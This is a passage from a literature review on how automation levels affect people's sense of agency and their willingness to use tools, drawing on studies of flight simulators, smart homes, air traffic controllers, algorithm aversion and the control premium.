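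The result matters for any tool that needs the operator's approval before it acts. At level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the dispatcher can refuse any proposal. But if she reacts like these participants, she will feel less like the person who sent the ambulance than if she had picked it herself.

Other experiments suggest that choosing matters separately from acting. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of how people interact with artificial agents, describes a study in which people's sense of agency was strongest when they had the most actions to choose from, weaker with a medium number and weakest with only one. In the drone experiment, by contrast, adding options beyond two hardly changed perceived autonomy.

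Even a pointless choice can make a difference. In one of their experiments, Chen and Zhang had 43 students inflate a balloon on a screen. The students earned money with each pump but lost it if the balloon burst. Once inflation had started it continued by itself, and they could stop it at any time. What varied was how it started:

- When students chose which key to press and when, they rated their control over the inflation at 5.12 out of 7.
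- When the computer named the key, the rating fell to 4.58.
- When it also told them to press within two seconds, the rating fell to 4.10.
- When inflation started without them, it fell to 3.77.

Each drop was statistically significant. Losing the choice of key lowered the rating by about half a point, more than losing the keypress did, even though the choice had no effect on the balloon. The students always decided when to stop, which was the decision that mattered for their earnings. The comparison may understate the effect of losing the keypress, because the computer had already taken over the choice of key and the timing. The students also read before each balloon how inflation would start, so some may have given lower ratings simply because they noticed they were doing less.

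### When the two measures disagree

Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, used a simple online game to separate choosing a direction from pressing a key. Participants moved a character to try to collect points. In one condition, they pressed the left or right arrow key, the computer spoke that direction aloud, and the character moved that way. In the other, they pressed the spacebar and the computer picked a direction at random.

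The 47 people whose data the researchers analysed mostly judged that they had caused the movement when they had chosen its direction. When they had pressed the spacebar and the computer had chosen at random, they mostly judged that they hadn't caused it, even if the choice earned them points. Choosing had no effect on their time estimates, however. In both cases, they underestimated the gap between their keypress and the computer's voice, which suggests binding, but not the gap between the voice and the movement.

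Didion and colleagues conclude that people immediately feel agency over the computer's first response to their instruction, here the spoken direction, but not over the final outcome, the movement, although they can judge on reflection that they caused it. The evidence is weakest for the claim that they don't feel agency over the movement. Before the main analysis, the researchers statistically removed the effect of each interval's length, which leaves errors that average roughly zero. If people underestimate one interval, the other will then tend to look overestimated. The data suggest that binding was stronger for the spoken direction than for the movement, but they are weaker evidence that the movement produced none.

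The finding about choice doesn't have this problem, and it conflicts with the flight simulator results, where the time estimates changed as soon as the machine chose the heading. The difference may come from the task, since picking left or right takes much less thought than working out how to avoid an aircraft. When players used the spacebar, they lost the choice and also couldn't tell which way the character would go until the computer spoke. That unpredictability may explain some of the drop in their ratings. The autopilot, by contrast, displayed its heading before the participant set the wheel.

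### What do the time estimates measure?

Berberian and colleagues tested only thirteen people. Because each person tried every setting, that was enough to detect a very large effect, but it was too few to show how much people differ. None of the participants was a professional pilot. An experienced pilot might miss choosing the heading more than a novice would, or might see the autopilot as just another instrument under the pilot's command.

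The missing keypress under full automation is a more serious problem. Moving can itself distort a person's sense of time, so the longer estimates in that setting may have little to do with agency. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Intentional Binding*. In their first experiment, people either pressed a key that changed the colour of an icon or just watched the icon appear and change colour, and the usual binding effect appeared. In the second, people pressed a key in both conditions, but in one condition the icon had already been changing colour and seemed likely to change again anyway. People didn't feel responsible for the change in that condition, but their time estimates were no different from those in the condition where they did feel responsible.

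This undermines the comparison between full automation and the other three settings, but not the comparisons among those three, which all included a keypress. Those comparisons face a different objection, which Gutzeit and colleagues also raise in general terms. Time can seem to pass faster when people are concentrating on something else. Someone who has just worked out a heading may still be wondering whether it was right, while someone whose autopilot did the work has little to think about except the time. Shorter estimates under manual control might therefore come from still thinking about the task.

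Researchers also disagree about whether binding depends on intention. Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, had people press a button in virtual reality or watch a virtual hand press it for them. Binding was equally strong either way. They argue that people perceive events as closer together in time when they take them to be cause and effect, whether or not anyone intended them. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* adds that where researchers have found an effect of intention, it has been rather small.

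Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, failed to replicate Suzuki's result. In their first experiment, 26 people estimated the delay at an average of 271 milliseconds after pressing the button themselves, 308 when the button moved without a visible hand, and 335 when they watched a virtual hand press it. Wiesing and Zimmermann had suspected that the original study hid this difference by mixing short and long delays at random, which makes people's estimates drift towards the average. But they found stronger binding for real presses even when they mixed the delays themselves, so the mixing can't fully explain the original result.

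Wiesing and Zimmermann conclude that binding comes from intention rather than causality. Their experiments don't quite establish this, because participants moved their hand when they pressed the button but only watched in the other two conditions. Gutzeit and colleagues kept the movement the same and found no difference. The results are compatible if acting affects the perception of time but feeling responsible for the result doesn't.

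Even if binding reflected only perceived causality, participants in the flight simulator would still have perceived a weaker link between their keypress and the outcome when the machine chose the heading, although the keypress was just as necessary as before. But the time estimates would no longer be independent evidence of what people felt, so the claim about automation would depend mainly on the ratings. Like the autonomy ratings in the drone experiment, those may partly reflect how much participants were actually allowed to do.

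### A prompt can be enough

A machine can affect people's time estimates without choosing between actions or carrying them out. Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, divided 180 people into three groups. The first group pressed a key whenever they liked, and a tone followed. The second pressed it only after the computer alerted them. In the third, the computer triggered the tone. Participants then reproduced the delay before the tone, which ranged from 1,250 to 2,250 milliseconds, by pressing the spacebar twice.

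People who acted on their own initiative reproduced the delay as 29 milliseconds too short, on average. Those who waited for the alert made it 31 milliseconds too long, and those who left everything to the computer made it 84 milliseconds too long (F(2,178) = 6.19, p = .002). The differences are consistent but small, at roughly 3% of the delay for each step toward automation. As with full automation in the flight simulator, people in the computer-triggered condition didn't press a key. People in the alert condition did, so the prompt itself seems to have made a difference.

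Participants also had to remember either two or eight letters during the task. The extra letters made the reproduced delays longer only in the group that waited for an alert, where the average error rose from 2 to 61 milliseconds (p = .011). If a busy mind made time seem shorter, the reproduced delays should have become shorter. This is only weak evidence against the idea that concentration explains the flight simulator results, because participants were still holding the letters in mind while they reproduced the delay.

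*Human-machine sense of agency* (Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes, 2021) used the same three kinds of control with delays of 500 to 1,500 milliseconds. Binding was again strongest when the computer intervened least, and it was stronger when people had less to remember. A dispatcher whose software keeps prompting her might feel less responsible for what she does, especially on a busy shift. Zanatto and colleagues recommend prompting operators about two seconds ahead to preserve their sense of control, but their experiment varied the delay after the keypress, not the warning before it.

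The effect of timing alone is less clear. According to Chen and Zhang, a 2023 study by Zanatto's group found that people's sense of agency fell when a machine restricted what they did or whether they did it, but not when it restricted only the timing. In Chen and Zhang's own experiment, however, a two-second deadline lowered agency ratings. The alert in the 2021 experiments may have had its effect because it prompted people to act, rather than because it limited when they could.

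### Help that leaves the goal alone

People's sense of agency doesn't always fall as the machine does more. For *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) asked 60 people, in two experiments of 30, to use a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving target. The participants weren't told that a computer was correcting part of their error. At 33% automation, for example, the computer moved the cursor a third of the way from where they had steered it to where it should have been.

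People felt more in control with 33% automation than with none. Their ratings at 66%, 80%, 85% and 90% did not differ significantly from those under manual control, and fell below them only at 95% and 100%. At 100% the joystick did nothing, and people felt less in control even though they thought they were performing better. Success can apparently increase people's sense of agency as long as they can credit it to themselves. The one-button group in the drone experiment may have been unable to do so. In an earlier experiment with a semi-automatic robot, which Berberian and colleagues describe in their review, people's feeling of control also depended on both how well they did and how much authority they had over the robot. Information about the robot's planned actions made no difference.

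The joystick study differs from the flight simulator in two ways that could explain the opposite pattern. Everyone was trying to reach the same spot, so the computer only helped them get there and never chose the goal. It also helped without their knowing. Secrecy probably isn't the whole explanation, because Ueda and colleagues cite an earlier study in which assistance raised people's sense of agency even when they knew about it. A dispatcher might therefore welcome software that steers an ambulance around traffic after she picks the ambulance, but feel less responsible if the software picks it.

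Driving can combine both kinds of automation. A car with Level 3 automation drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver has to take over when the car signals. *Examining Drivers’ Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026) is a simulator study with 33 participants on how these transfers of control affect drivers' sense of agency, trust and perception of danger, and whether drivers agree with the car's decisions to hand over control. The flight simulator study didn't measure whether participants agreed with the automation's choices, so it can't show whether they felt more responsible for a heading they would have chosen anyway.

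## Does more automation make people less willing to use a tool?

People who feel less autonomous, or less responsible for what happens, may still be willing to use a tool. A dispatcher on a busy shift might feel that the software is sending the ambulances and be glad of it. Several researchers have therefore tested the effect of automation on willingness directly, by comparing how willing people are to use tools that automate more or less of the same task. Some gave people a working tool or a simulation, while others used vignettes, which are short descriptions of an imaginary situation that differ only in the details the researchers want to test.

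### Less to read, but less wish to use it

Ulfert, Antoni and Ellwart (2022) report two vignette studies in *The role of agent autonomy in using decision support systems at work*. According to the review *Dealing with information overload*, the first had 244 participants and the second had 500, some of them students and some employees. Participants imagined a tool that helped with emails or customer service. The descriptions varied how much the tool did, which stages of the work it took over and how much control the user kept.

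With high machine autonomy, participants expected a lower information load but more technostress (stress caused by technology), and they were less inclined to use the tool. Job experience weakened these effects.

The technology acceptance model alone would not have predicted this result. Participants recognised that the tool would save them some work and still wanted it less, so something else must have outweighed the convenience. Loss of control is an obvious candidate, but the finding is about machine autonomy as a whole. A more autonomous tool does more, moves into later stages and leaves the user less control, and people might mind only one of these differences. The fall in intention needn't be large either. A study that splits 500 people into two equal groups has a good chance of detecting a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual conventions.

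Accounts of the stress result conflict. Ulfert and colleagues report that their data showed higher technostress, whereas Faas and colleagues cite the same work as finding no evidence that highly autonomous tools increase stress. Both could be right if stress about the technology rose but general stress didn't, or if the results differed between the two studies. Ulfert and colleagues are the better authority on their own data, but I'd rely on the stress finding less than on the fall in intention to use. Occupational health researchers haven't settled whether automation generally increases stress. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* describes automation as a stressor in jobs where it restricts workers' control and a resource in jobs where it extends what they can do. Graf, Müller and Antoni (2025), in *More or less?*, examined overload, workload and perceived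 stress with a software agent at different levels of automation. These factors may lead people to want or refuse a tool, but they don't measure willingness to use it.

The task also seems to matter. The review of information overload recommends this kind of tool for email inboxes, especially for experienced employees, but reports no demonstrated benefit for customer service. This may be because an employee can still find an email the software has misfiled, while a customer on the phone hears a wrong answer straight away.

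A similar trade-off appears with large language models. *The role of (voluntary) large language model use and individual needs* compares three groups totaling about 500 people. Those whose employer instructed them to use a model had considerably less role overload than those who didn't use one (d = 0.81), but also considerably less autonomy in making decisions (d = 0.76). Those who used a model voluntarily also had less overload than non-users, but at least as much autonomy. So a tool's apparent effect on autonomy can come at least partly from being told to use it. If a vignette doesn't make clear who decided to introduce the tool, participants have to guess.

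### The controllers' tipping point

Air traffic controllers are a more demanding test, because the tool would take over work they already do for a living. In the doctoral thesis *Automation acceptance in air traffic management*, Bekier looked for the point between no automation and full automation where resistance begins, and called it the tipping point. In the first of three studies, controllers read about two fictitious decision-making tools and judged them in an online survey.

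Controllers accepted automation up to the point where the tool took the decision away from them. This finding, from the people with the most at stake, is the most direct support for the idea that people start to object when a tool makes the choice for them.

It is less clear whether a tool that leaves the controller a veto "takes the decision away". Some controllers would say they still make the decision as long as they can veto it, while others would say they lost it when the tool began to choose, even if it waits for their consent. A designer who wants to stay below the tipping point needs to know which view is typical.

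Bekier also tested three common explanations for why some people accept automation more readily than others: age, trust and job satisfaction. Together they explained between 4% and 7% of the variance in controllers' willingness to accept it, and which of them mattered depended on what the tool was for. Explaining 4% of the variance is equivalent to a correlation of 0.2, so these factors would barely have helped predict whether a controller was willing to accept automation.

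The loss of the decision does not necessarily explain the other 93% or more of the variation. Age and trust vary between controllers, while the threshold is a difference between versions of a tool. Even if every controller objected at the same point, the survey would still contain plenty of unexplained variation in how strongly they objected. Some of it is surely noise, since few people answer questions about a hypothetical tool consistently.

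In the third study, Bekier found the tipping point at the same level among people who weren't controllers. In *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology*, Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2011) had drawn three themes from interviews with 20 controllers, namely user-friendliness, functionality and quality. These themes did little to predict the non-controllers' answers.

The match between controllers and students suggests that the threshold doesn't depend on professional pride or years of training. It may also result partly from the method. The step where the tool takes over the decision stands out on any list that runs from informing people to deciding for them, so both groups may treat it as the natural cutoff.

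The match is also hard to reconcile with the vignette studies. If job experience makes people more tolerant of machine autonomy, as Ulfert and colleagues found, controllers should tolerate more of it than novices do. Perhaps experience affects how much people dislike an autonomous tool but not the level of autonomy at which they start to dislike it. Or perhaps experience of office work helps people see what they would gain from a tool that sorts email, while controllers see less to gain from giving up the part of the job they are best at.

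### A smart home that asks first

Halvachi and colleagues had people try a simulated home before judging it. Participants moved around a virtual living room in a web browser, used a simulated phone to switch devices on and off, and worked through short lists of tasks. Each person tried one version of the home. The versions differed in which of the four levels of automation they used, how often the home intervened, and how much it contradicted what the person had just done. In one version, the participant comes home on a summer afternoon and turns on the lights, and the home turns them off again to save energy.

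| What the home did | Acceptance | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Only obeyed commands | 3.93 | 6.71 |
| Gave information or suggestions | 3.75 | 5.12 |
| Chose an action and waited for a "yes" | 4.43 | 6.35 |
| Acted without asking or telling | 3.89 | 5.83 |

Acceptance differed between the levels of automation (F(3,112) = 2.77, p = .04). Automation level explained about 7% of the variance that the other factors left unexplained. But acceptance didn't fall steadily as automation rose. People were most accepting of the home that chose an action and waited for approval, and they accepted the fully automatic home about as much as one that did nothing on its own.

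Halvachi and colleagues don't report comparisons of acceptance between pairs of automation levels. A rough calculation from their averages, assuming equal group sizes and correcting for the number of comparisons, suggests that the only reliable difference is people's preference for the home that proposed an action over the one that merely informed them. Acceptance was lower for the home that acted than for the one that proposed, as expected if more automation makes people less willing to use a tool, but this difference could be due to chance.

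The most accepted smart home selected the action itself and let people only consent or refuse, which counts against the idea that people object as soon as a machine selects the action. The drone experiment seems to point the other way, since people with a single live button had the same two options but felt less autonomous than everyone else. This may be because refusing the smart home's action left the lights as they were, while refusing the only available action in the drone experiment led to a crash. The studies also measured different things, acceptance and autonomy, and people might accept a tool that makes them feel somewhat less autonomous.

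Two of the eight items on the acceptance questionnaire covered whether people could decide on tasks themselves at any time and whether the system left them enough control. Even someone eager to buy the fully automatic home would have had to rate it lower on these items. It still scored about the same overall as the manual home, which suggests that people may have liked other things about it, but the published averages don't separate the items.

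Contradicting people had a clearer effect on acceptance than automation did. Average acceptance was 4.24 when the home rarely or never worked against the participant and 3.76 when it often did (p = .01). How often the home intervened made no difference overall (p = .79). When there was little conflict, people trusted the fully automatic home about as much as the manual one (p = .18), but when there was a lot, they trusted it less (p = .03). Participants may have been reacting more to being opposed than to having things done for them. A dispatcher could likewise object more to software that recalls an ambulance she has just sent than to software that sends one before she has chosen.

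Halvachi and colleagues conclude that conflict reduces trust and acceptance more in a highly automated home than in a less automated one. The evidence for acceptance is weak, because the interaction only just reached significance (p = .047) and the detailed comparisons they publish cover only trust. It is also unclear what "high conflict" means at the lowest level of automation, since it is hard to see how a home that only obeys commands could contradict anyone.

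The analysis also includes only 128 of the 324 people who responded, or about eight for each of the 16 combinations of conditions. The researchers dropped the rest for reasons such as finishing too quickly or answering inconsistently. That is sensible for an unpaid online survey, but people who had just struggled to use a light switch may have been more likely to give erratic answers, and removing them could have changed the comparison. Most of those who remained were young men with a lot of computer experience. None of the effects of the level of automation on acceptance, alone or in combination with other factors, would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the seven tests in that analysis, though the differences in trust between the levels would remain significant after such a correction (p < .001).

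Trust and acceptance correlated at 0.57 in this experiment, so trust accounted for about a third of the variation in acceptance, several times as much as all of Bekier's predictors together. Part of the gap is probably due to the questions, since one acceptance item was about whether people could count on the home, which is close to trusting it. The participants had also just used the home they were rating, whereas the controllers' tools were fictitious, so they had no experience on which to base any trust.

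### Recording a pill

*Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) reports a clearer fall in willingness when people used a prototype that recognised medicines and recorded when they took them. Fifty-three participants tried three versions in three situations: taking a medicine on time, missing a dose and picking up the wrong medicine.

In the first version, the user started the recognition and confirmed the result before the system recorded anything. In the second, the user started the recognition, but the system recorded the dose without asking for confirmation and offered an undo button. In the third, the system started the recognition, recorded the dose and offered no routine way to confirm or undo. All three versions used the same recognition process. This avoids the problem in the snowshoe experiment, where the AI that decided was also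 more reliable than the one that made suggestions.

The fully automatic version interrupted people less, but they rated it lower on autonomy, trust, transparency, dignity and satisfaction. They preferred automation that saved routine effort and still let them correct it. So people don't seem to have minded giving up the confirmation much, as long as they could reverse the result.

The last step both made the system act on its own initiative and removed the undo button. A fully automatic version with an undo button would show which change people minded. People also had a practical reason to want the button. A system like this can mistake handling a medicine for swallowing it, and in this design a caregiver could look at the record. Someone who opens the packet, gets distracted and never takes the pill would want to correct the entry even if she didn't care about control.

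The medication study's design may also have made the difference easier to notice, because each participant used all three versions and the automatic one could seem to lack something. In the smart home study, where each person saw only one version, the fully automatic home did no worse than the manual one. New employees who have never used another tool are probably closer to the smart home participants. Employees whose existing tool suddenly stops requiring their approval are more like the participants in the medication study.

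### When people prefer full automation

Some people like a tool better when it does everything. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* reports an experiment in which 28 people used brain signals to control robots for everyday tasks. They found full automation much less demanding than manual or shared control (F(2,54) = 31.85, p < .001), but shared control was not reliably less demanding than manual control (p = .33). Usability ratings also rose with automation (F(2,54) = 21.10, p < .001). Both effects are large.

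The usability questionnaire comes close to measuring acceptance, because the first of its ten items is about whether the person would like to use the system frequently. These participants had used the robots, so they didn't have to guess how using them would feel.

Controlling a robot through a brain interface is hard work, so having to steer it may feel more like a chore than like freedom. Controllers seem to differ, because the decisions a tool would take from them are the core of a job they spent years learning. The results of a study on willingness to use automation may therefore depend as much on how unpleasant the manual version is as on how much control the automatic one removes.

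### A sudden fall or a gradual one?

The controllers' acceptance fell once automation passed a threshold. In the medication study, the clear drop came with the fully automatic version, while in the smart home study, acceptance rose and then dipped as automation increased. Ulfert and colleagues' main finding compares high machine autonomy with lower autonomy, so it doesn't show where between the two acceptance fell.

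Studies of related attitudes also suggest that people tolerate a good deal of automation before they object. In a study of hiring decisions, *Trust in hybrid human-automated decision-support* (Kares, 2023), people trusted support from a human and a system together about as much as support from a human alone, but trusted fully automated decisions less. *Is it me or is it us* reports a preregistered experiment in which 94 people worked with agents that had no, partial or high autonomy. Their sense of being a team with the agent was strongest with partial autonomy. Trust and team spirit are not the same as willingness to use a tool, but neither fell steadily as automation increased.

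A drop in acceptance between two neighbouring levels of automation doesn't prove that people have a threshold. The step from a tool that suggests to a tool that decides may add more automation than the steps before it. If so, acceptance would fall further there even if people disliked each extra bit of automation equally.

Averages can also hide a threshold. Suppose one dispatcher refuses any tool that proposes a vehicle, another refuses only tools that act without her consent, and a third refuses only tools she cannot veto. Each has a sharp limit, but their average acceptance declines gradually as automation increases. To distinguish sharp individual limits from a gradual decline in each person, researchers need to test the same people at several levels of automation and publish the individual results. If most people share a limit, an employer can automate freely up to it, but if limits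 differ, any standard setting will be unacceptable to some operators, and it may be better to let operators choose their own settings.

### Judging a tool that nobody has used

The two results that best fit the claim, from Ulfert and colleagues and from the controllers' survey, both come from people who only imagined the tool. Vignettes do let researchers ask about a tool before anyone builds it, the use considered in *Using Experimental Vignettes to Study Early-Stage Automation Adoption* (2020), and hold everything constant except the detail of interest. When researchers assign the descriptions at random, they can conclude that a difference in the descriptions caused a difference in the answers.

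However, the difference it caused was in how willing people said they were to use a tool. A reader can grasp from one sentence that a tool will make the decision, but that sentence can't convey the relief of not having to sort the two-hundredth email of the week. Vignettes may therefore make the loss of control more vivid than the benefit, which would exaggerate people's unwillingness. They could equally understate it, because people reading a vignette don't experience the tool's mistakes, such as sending the wrong ambulance. In *Altering user' acceptance of automation through prior automation exposure*, 40 people accepted less automation after working with it in an air traffic control simulation than before.

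Halvachi and colleagues built their virtual home partly because people who have never lived with a technology may not understand it well enough to answer questions about it. In their earlier work, people who had tried a simulation gave more accurate answers than people with no picture of the system. Still, participants in a simulated home don't have to sit in the dark when it turns off the lights or pay for it.

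Even with a real tool, people's intentions predict their later use poorly when they have only just been introduced to it. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw asked people about their intentions after a one-hour introduction to a program and again at the end of 14 weeks. The early intentions correlated with later use at only 0.35, explaining about 12% of the variance in use, while the correlation at the end of the 14 weeks was 0.63. Participants in the vignette studies had not had even a one-hour introduction to the tool they were judging.

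## Does the loss of control itself explain the refusal?

People may want to keep a decision because they expect to make it better than the tool, or because they want to step in when the tool makes a mistake. In both cases control is a means to a good result, so a reliable enough tool should overcome their reluctance. But they may also value control for its own sake. Some of them would then turn down a tool they knew was better, and improving its accuracy would help only a little. To separate these motives, researchers look for people who keep control even when they expect to be worse off for it.

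### Paying to keep control

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), in *The Control Premium*, used a quiz to look for such people. Each participant previewed ten questions from her quiz and ten from an anonymous partner's. She estimated her chance of answering each of her questions correctly and her partner's chance of answering each of his, under a payment rule that rewarded honest estimates. She then made ten choices, each between two bets. One paid $20 if she later answered a particular question correctly, and the other paid $20 if her partner correctly answered a different one. She saw only her two estimates while choosing, so she knew what each bet was worth to her.

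Suppose she had given herself a 50% chance and her partner a 56% chance. The bet on herself is worth 0.50 × $20 = $10.00 on average, and the bet on her partner 0.56 × $20 = $11.20. If she still bets on herself, she gives up $1.20 in expected winnings so that the money depends on her own answer.

That is about what the average participant would pay to bet on herself. Owens and his colleagues calculated that, on average, participants would still bet on themselves when they were up to 5.97 percentage points behind their partners, a gap worth $1.19. Since the average bet earned $8.04, people were giving up about 15% of their expected winnings.

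The figure depends on how one treats people whose exact limit is unknown. Someone who bets on her partner when she is 20 points behind, and on herself when they are level, could have a limit anywhere in between. The $1.19 estimate uses the midpoint, ten points, as her limit, even though she never gave up any money. Counting people like her as zero lowers the average to $0.62, or about 8% of expected winnings.

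By that stricter count, 18 of the 69 people with a consistent limit accepted worse odds to bet on themselves, 6 accepted worse odds to avoid doing so, and 45 did neither. A minority therefore accounted for most of the average. Even they would give up only so much, because participants almost always took the better bet when the odds differed by more than 20 points. If operators are similar, a preference for control could decide whether they accept a tool that is about as good as they are, but not one that is far better.

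Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) reported in the journal version that people bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, although their stated beliefs justified doing so only 56.4% of the time. In the 2012 version, the gap was smaller among people who had their estimates in front of them, at 59.9% against 56.3%. A separate group, who saw the questions but never gave estimates, bet on themselves in 64.9% of choices. People may be less willing to bet on themselves at a cost when they can see that cost in numbers.

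Giving people more information about a partner didn't lower the average price they paid for control. The researchers wanted to test whether people simply prefer the bet they understand, since they may know less about a partner than about themselves. They told one group the partner's own estimate, his score on an earlier quiz and the share of previous participants who had answered the question correctly.

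Betting on yourself in a quiz is still different from making a decision. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) studied decisions more directly in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. They asked people in charge of a project on what terms they would hand the decision to someone else. Later, the same people put a price on lotteries that had the same payoffs and odds as keeping the decision or handing it over, but involved no decision. They tended to value the "handing over" lottery more highly, so they had been giving up an option they considered better in order to stay in charge.

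Both experiments make a good case that some people pay for control, but neither involved a machine, and what people were paying for is debatable. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests that they want to be the author of a result. It also cites evidence that people dislike interference, meaning they don't want others to affect their payoff. A dispatcher who wants authorship might be happy with a tool that proposes a vehicle as long as she can add something of her own, while one who dislikes interference might object to the proposal itself.

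### A forecast that people can nudge

The best-known evidence involving an algorithm comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. They asked 288 people to predict how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. The researchers told everyone that a statistical model making the same predictions was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before starting, most participants chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus.

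When choosing the model meant using its forecasts unchanged, 32% of participants chose it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, cut the permitted adjustment to almost nothing:

| Permitted adjustment | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
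| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

Adjusting a forecast by two percentiles barely improves it when it is off by 17.5, and the bonus changed only with every five percentiles of average error. People allowed to make this adjustment didn't use all of it, moving the forecasts by 1.33 percentiles on average. The permission to adjust was worth almost no money, yet it raised use of the model by 21 percentage points. This is strong evidence that people want some control regardless of what it achieves. The pattern resembles the drone experiment, where adding a second working button mattered much more than adding the next four.

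Dietvorst and colleagues start instead from the idea that people can't stand errors they know are coming and want to be able to step in. Someone could imagine catching a terrible forecast without working out how little a two-percentile adjustment would help. That person would be misjudging performance rather than valuing control for its own sake. The preference also isn't specific to machines, since people in a supplementary experiment preferred a previous participant's forecasts when they could modify them.

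In the third experiment, 818 people first made ten forecasts by an assigned method, and those who had been able to adjust the model came to think it performed better. Letting people adjust the model might therefore increase its use partly by improving their opinion of it. In the first two experiments, though, the researchers found no interesting differences in how accurate people thought the model was.

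The basic result has also appeared in other tasks. Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, had 157 students either forecast a share price themselves or leave it to a computer. Of those who couldn't change the computer's forecasts, 44% chose the computer, compared with 69% of those who could move each forecast by up to €5.

A third group could influence the computer only beforehand, by choosing how much weight it gave to market sentiment, and 58% of this group chose the computer. Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that influence over the output works better than influence over the input. The order of the three groups' shares fits that conclusion, but groups of about 52 people are too small to establish the order. By a rough calculation from the published shares, the 58% does not differ reliably from either of the other figures.

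*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 280 people predicted how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. Among those who had to choose between the model and their own judgement, 51.1% chose the model when they couldn't adjust it, compared with 73.9% when they could (p = .003). Half of the participants also saw graphs of how weather and time of day affected the forecast. The graphs made little difference to the choice, as 63.9% chose the model after seeing them and 60.2% chose it without them (p = .724).

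Neither replication reproduces the most telling part of the original, however, because both allowed adjustments large enough to be useful. Participants in the bicycle study could move a forecast by 50 when the model's average error was 80, and those in the share price study could move one by €5, the width of a whole payment band. Of the 68 people who beat the bicycle model, 67 could see its predictions, so wanting to adjust such a model may be sensible. The case that people value control for its own sake still depends heavily on the original's two-percentile result.

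In *Controllability in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2025) studied customers who had real savings with a robo-advisor, a service whose software invests people's money for them. Giving customers control over the process raised their attention by about 29% and restored their deposits, but it cut returns by 3.9 percentage points because they kept rebalancing by hand. The deposits suggest that control made customers more willing to use the service, but we can't tell from them whether customers enjoyed the control or wrongly expected to profit from it.

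### Performance, risk and power

Asking people what they expect from a tool can help distinguish these motives. In *Can I Control My Robo-Advisor?*, Rühr, Berger and Hess (2019) described investment services that differed in how much they automated and how much control they left the user. Separating automation from control is useful because a service can do nearly all the work and still let the customer stop a trade.

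Rühr and colleagues found that more automation made people expect better performance from an investment service, while more user control made it seem less risky. They therefore recommend increasing automation while leaving users in control. Users want both high returns and a say in how to get them, which *Robo-Advisor Configuration* (2020) calls a "performance-control dilemma". But a wish for control isn't necessarily a wish for autonomy, since a customer who cares only about money would still want a way to stop a bad investment.

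Frank and Otterbring (2023), in *Autonomy, Power and the Special Case of Scarcity*, tested a more psychological explanation. They first asked 190 Americans about two versions of an AI assistant that watches the price of a television. One notifies the customer when the savings are greatest, while the other buys the television at that moment, with the customer's money and without notice. On a seven-point scale, people rated their likelihood of using the assistant at 4.75 if it only notified them and 2.56 if it made the purchase. The difference is large (d = −1.14), but each person rated both versions, which makes any contrast easier to notice.

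In five further experiments with 1,981 people, shoppers were again less willing to adopt a highly autonomous assistant. They also felt less powerful with one, and this feeling statistically accounted for at least part of their reluctance. Both effects shrank when popular products were selling out fast, as on Black Friday.

Under scarcity, shoppers' loss of power and their reluctance to use the assistant shrank together. This suggests the two are linked, because a sense of power unrelated to adoption might have stayed low while adoption recovered. But scarcity also makes an assistant that buys quickly more useful. Shoppers may have wanted it for its speed and then felt more powerful because they expected it to get them what they wanted.

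An assistant that spends someone's money without telling them also poses a financial risk, as in the robo-advisor study. A sense of power also isn't the same as autonomy, which Deci and Ryan count as a basic need, unlike power. A shopper could feel powerless beside a tool she freely chose and approves of.

Not all earlier studies found reluctance, either. In one that Frank and Otterbring reviewed, with 1,388 participants, people were *more* inclined to use highly autonomous products once the researchers controlled for how valuable the products seemed. Few of the studies they reviewed varied the machine's autonomy experimentally.

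### Would a human expert do any better?

People who refuse an automatic decision may be refusing the machine rather than the loss of control. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, separated these explanations by also letting human experts make the decision for people. In three experiments, 841 people chose between a human and an algorithm to help with investing or dating.

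In the first experiment, 211 people imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and rated their preference between a human expert and an algorithm, from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). Each adviser either made a recommendation and waited for approval, or chose the investments and moved the money automatically. Each also promised a return of either 3% or 21%. The researchers varied both features independently for each adviser, which produced 16 scenarios.

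The average answer was 3.75, which is not significantly different from the neutral 4 (p = .127), so people showed no clear dislike of the algorithm itself. Across the three experiments, they cared about both control and results, but weighted them differently depending on whether the decision was about money or romance.

A general distaste for machines is therefore a poor explanation of the refusal, at least when people know what each adviser offers. The result supports control as a reason, but doesn't show how much money people would give up to keep it. Someone who prefers an adviser that returns 3% and asks permission to one that returns 21% and doesn't ask would give up £180 on every £1,000 invested. A premium of the size that Owens and colleagues found would be hard to detect with a gap that wide. Final say also included permission to take money from the participant's bank account, which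 people might want to keep for safety.

### Taking a freedom away

Operators may also refuse a tool because it takes away a freedom they used to have. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that when people believe they are free to do something and that freedom is threatened, they feel an urge to win it back, which he called reactance. Reactance can make people angry, lead them to do the forbidden thing, or make the lost option more attractive. The urge is stronger when the freedom is more important.

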